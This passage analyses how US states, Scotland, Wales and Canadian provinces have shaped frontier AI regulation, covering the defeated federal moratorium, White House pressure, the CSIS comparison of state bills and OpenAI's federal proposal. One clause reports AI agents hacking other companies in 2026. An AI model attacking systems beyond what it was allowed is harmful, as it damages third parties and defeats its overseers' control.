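State officials from both parties campaigned against it. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and 260 legislators from all 50 states wrote in June. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote a few days before the Senate voted.

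Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cared about the moratorium because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she withdrew her support a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

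That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once he had lost. The outcome depended on a few Republicans. Their party held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican votes were enough to defeat it.

The states probably made a difference, but Democrats, child safety groups, musicians and some prominent conservatives would have opposed the clause anyway. The governors' letter made it easier for Republican senators to vote against their leaders. Tennessee's law may have mattered more than any letter, because it gave Blackburn something specific to defend.

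Severe risk was a minor theme in this campaign, but the result affected state laws that address it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium, and California enacted SB 53 that September. The House version of the moratorium would have made both laws unenforceable for a decade.

### The White House presses the states

Late in 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried again to block state AI laws and failed. The president then signed Executive Order 14365, and in 2026 his officials argued against such laws directly to state legislatures.

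*Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, an update from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, describes a Tennessee bill that covered both frontier models and companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Ken Yager, praised it to a committee on March 24 and told stories of families the chatbots had harmed. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models.

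In Missouri, opponents of a bill on AI liability warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. Frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed after federal pressure, according to MultiState.

The administration doesn't seem to have needed to carry out its financial threat. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from mid-June, found no sign that it had withheld any money. Despite the threat, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described Illinois to the reporter as "pretty independent."

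Most state bills fail even without federal pressure, so the stalled bills are weak evidence that the pressure worked. Tennessee is better evidence because the bill's sponsor changed his position so quickly. All five states in MultiState's account have Republican governors, while the three that enacted frontier AI laws have Democratic ones, so the pressure probably worked best on the president's own party.

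Unfortunately, it also affected which provisions survived. The executive order spares child safety laws, and MultiState found that legislators were turning to chatbot bills as the safer choice. Tennessee's bill kept its protections for children but lost its provisions on frontier models. The child protections are worth having, but they do almost nothing to reduce severe risk.

### Why the successful bills look alike

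*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine approaches to frontier AI up to June 2026. Six are state bills, two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic.

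All nine expect developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The modest bills passed, but Governor Newsom vetoed the most demanding one, California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on the companies that supply computing power.

Demanding ideas can move between states, and what counts as a modest measure can evidently change within a year. New York's legislators included outside evaluation in an early version of the RAISE Act and then removed it. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but took it out before the final vote. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement in SB 315. The shutdown requirement had disappeared from the newer bills that CSIS studied, but Newsom revived it in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked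 other companies.

CSIS thinks the rules in California and elsewhere are similar mainly because the same people and companies were involved everywhere. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of another EU group and a lead author of California's expert report. Legislators in different states coordinated their bills, and the same few developers lobbied on all of them. There was also some copying from California, since the final RAISE Act took up thresholds like those in SB 53.

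This should encourage small governments, because taking part in those discussions requires few resources. Scotland has already done something similar. It joined the British committee that contributes to international AI standards and took a seat on the expert council of an AI testing hub in the German state of Hessen, according to *Develop Ethical and Regulatory Frameworks for AI in Scotland*, a progress report on Scotland's earlier AI strategy.

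Governments that copy a law also copy its mistakes. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI that found only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in all three enacted state laws. Epoch estimates training compute, so the true number may be higher, but the laws could still miss many very capable models. The EU starts its strictest duties at 10^25 operations and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. A state that wanted to improve on SB 53 could give its officials the same power.

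CSIS also warns that the shared measures are the minimum that everyone involved could accept. Agreement among nine documents is good evidence of what can pass, but it doesn't show that the measures prevent disasters.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By June 2026 it was offering much more. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules first and Congress then adopts them nationwide.

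The plan has three parts:

1. Congress would turn the shared content of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law. Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect model weights and hire outside auditors every year. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks, though states could still experiment with youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.
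2. Congress would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Once the office had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release.
3. The federal government would prepare for harm that rules and testing failed to prevent, partly by investing in defences against biological and cyber attacks.

The proposed mandatory federal testing would go beyond the state laws, but the federal office could only recommend changes to a model, not block its release. If the office missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement without repealing it by underfunding the office, and the states would already have lost their power to fill the gap.

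The state laws seem to have made OpenAI willing to concede more in exchange for preemption. Between its two proposals, two states enacted frontier laws and a third legislature passed one. But federal officials had also become more worried for unrelated reasons. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself, led the White House in the spring of 2026 to consider reviewing models before release. Washington might have acted on frontier AI even without the state laws. The states' clearest contribution was to have legislative text ready for federal lawmakers to use. Seven weeks after OpenAI published its plan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act offered a similar bargain.

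States that only buy AI can also use the part of this document where OpenAI proposes that federal agencies avoid products based on unevaluated frontier models in sensitive work. A state purchasing officer who asks for an evaluation can point out that a leading developer has proposed much the same rule.

### What Scotland asks of Westminster

The Scottish Government published its AI strategy for 2026 to 2031 in March 2026. Ministers promised to press for two things by 2027: a UK law that includes the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI, and UK rules that help Scottish businesses sell in the European Union. One of the OECD principles covers robustness, security and safety. Ministers also promised to review whether devolved services need extra safeguards and to use that review to move closer to the EU's AI Act.

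They barely consider severe risk. The strategy's table of risks covers privacy, jobs, the environment, renewable energy, gender inequality, domestic infrastructure and disruption to particular industries, but not mass casualties or loss of control.

Closer alignment with the EU could still reduce severe risk, because the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cyber security. If the UK adopted those duties, frontier developers would face binding safety rules in a second large market. But Scottish ministers want alignment mainly for trade. Most of those duties don't apply to a Glasgow company that builds a product on someone else's model, so the UK could make it easier for that company to export without imposing the duties on frontier developers.

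Earlier Scottish requests achieved little. In *Artificial intelligence*, a letter he wrote as Scotland's innovation minister, Lochhead (2023) asked the UK government for a meeting of all four UK nations before that autumn's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A UK spokesperson replied that the government was "already working extensively with devolved administrations", which The Herald reported as a rejection. In a later letter quoted by The Herald, Lochhead complained that the UK nations hadn't been invited to the summit and said his Welsh and Northern Irish colleagues were also disappointed.

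Scottish officials also commented on the UK's 2023 White Paper on AI regulation and on its negotiations over a Council of Europe treaty. The UK government decided in early 2024 to keep its voluntary approach for the time being, and it signed the treaty that September. Nothing published shows that Scotland's comments changed either decision.

By late 2026, UK ministers were speaking about frontier AI with more urgency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, drawing on expert advice, warned that the technology could reach a "tipping point" and do more harm than good without new guardrails (Lynch and Corbett, 2026, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). But his government wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated law, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement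 on AI regulation* (2026). Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

None of this appears to be a response to Scotland, but it affects what Scottish ministers could usefully request. They could ask for a say in the UK's position for the G20, or for a domestic law that doesn't depend on other countries acting first.

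The Scottish government that took office after the May 2026 election doesn't appear to have withdrawn the strategy, but its attention seems to be elsewhere. *'We need to take the public with us on AI'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a November speech in which Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, spoke about guidance for data centres, better public services and a recent protest of 6,000 people in Edinburgh. Nothing in the report concerns frontier developers or a UK law. The first good test will come in 2027, when the government is due to publish an update on the strategy.

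### Wales and its governing party

The nearest Welsh equivalent is the AI Plan for Wales, which the previous government published in November 2025. The plan presents AI as a way to improve public services, raise productivity, create good jobs and help people use the Welsh language. The Welsh Government also set up an Office for AI to coordinate the work and an advisory group of experts from universities, industry and the public sector. Wales doesn't appear to have made requests of Westminster comparable to Scotland's.

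One possible reason is a common belief that AI is a matter for the UK government. The Learned Society of Wales (2025) calls AI "a reserved matter", but adds that it overlaps with much of the Welsh Government's work. AI isn't on the list of reserved matters, even if many rules for developers would fall under subjects that are. In any case, a Welsh minister doesn't need legal power over a subject to lobby for a law on it.

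Plaid Cymru, which supports Welsh independence, formed a new government in May 2026 under First Minister Rhun ap Iorwerth. On its *Digital* policy page, the party promises help for technology businesses, more purchasing of digital services within Wales and training for workers. In September the government agreed to give data and expertise to Cosine, a London AI company, to improve its model's Welsh. Wales had made a similar deal with OpenAI two years earlier (Peters, 2026, *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*). The Welsh Government has therefore had something a frontier developer wanted, and it used this to help the language. It could also have asked the developer to tell it about serious safety incidents.

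Plaid Cymru has done its most direct work on severe risk in London. In October one of its MPs, Ben Lake, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on the development of superintelligent AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). The next month, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate Lake was about to lead as the first of its kind.

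Lake speaks for his party at Westminster, not for the Welsh Government. With only a handful of MPs, Plaid Cymru can't force a law through, but a debate obliges a UK minister to respond in public. Welsh ministers could formally make the same demands, which would take little effort and make one MP's campaign the position of a government.

### The quiet Canadian provinces

Canadian premiers meet regularly through the Council of the Federation, and federal and provincial ministers meet on subjects from health to justice. None of these groups appears to have issued a joint statement on severe AI risk. The provinces also left little public record of their views on the duties for developers in the federal AI bill that died in January 2025.

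Privacy regulators have been more active. In December 2023 the federal, provincial and territorial regulators published joint principles for generative AI, but these deal with personal information and fairness. In early 2024 an innovation council that advises Quebec's government recommended a framework law on AI, but the province has yet to pass one.

A province has two reasons not to press Ottawa for AI regulation. Premiers are competing for data centres and may worry that calling for tougher rules would put off investors. Asking Ottawa to regulate AI could also look like giving up provincial power over business and liability, which Quebec in particular guards closely. A province could reduce the second risk by supporting only a narrow federal law on severe harm, similar to the scheme for systemic financial risk that the Supreme Court of Canada accepted in 2018.

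Provinces could also act together without Ottawa. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada, a body of government and private lawyers, drafts model statutes that provinces can adopt. Most provinces based their electronic contract laws on a text it finished in 1999. A model law on safety frameworks could work the same way, and Prince Edward Island would not need to hire its own experts.

### Does a patchwork do more harm than good?

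Developers and federal officials object that separate demands from dozens of governments will waste safety staff's time and undermine national policy. The objection has some merit. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and Illinois usually allow 15 days. The EU sets four deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Sorting out these requirements during an emergency would take a company's safety team away from dealing with the model.

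The burden of complying with current laws looks manageable, though. Their main duties apply only to large developers, and CSIS found that the core requirements are nearly the same everywhere. A developer can write one framework and prepare every report to the shortest deadline. Companies have coped with state laws that differed more than these. California passed the first state law on notifying people of data breaches in 2002, and by 2018 every state had its own slightly different version. Congress still hasn't replaced them with a general federal law.

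The objection is stronger against demands that governments make through contracts, permits and grants, because far more governments can make them. If a thousand cities each write their own questions about dangerous capabilities, developers will ignore the questions or send every city the same vague answer. Governments can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on one set of questions, as the GovAI Coalition has done for everyday AI risks.

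A national government also has to negotiate with other countries, and local demands can interfere, as Massachusetts's boycott of Burma did. But a state that publishes a draft law or asks for a stronger national one doesn't restrict what negotiators can agree to. It may even help them by showing which duties developers can accept.

Local action puts political pressure on national legislators, as the moratorium fight showed. It also gives them legal text to use, which supporters describe as already tested. That text has made it past lobbyists, committees and governors, but almost nobody has enforced it against a developer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect yet. If Congress copies the wording now and stops the states from changing it, the country will lose the chance to find out which version works best.
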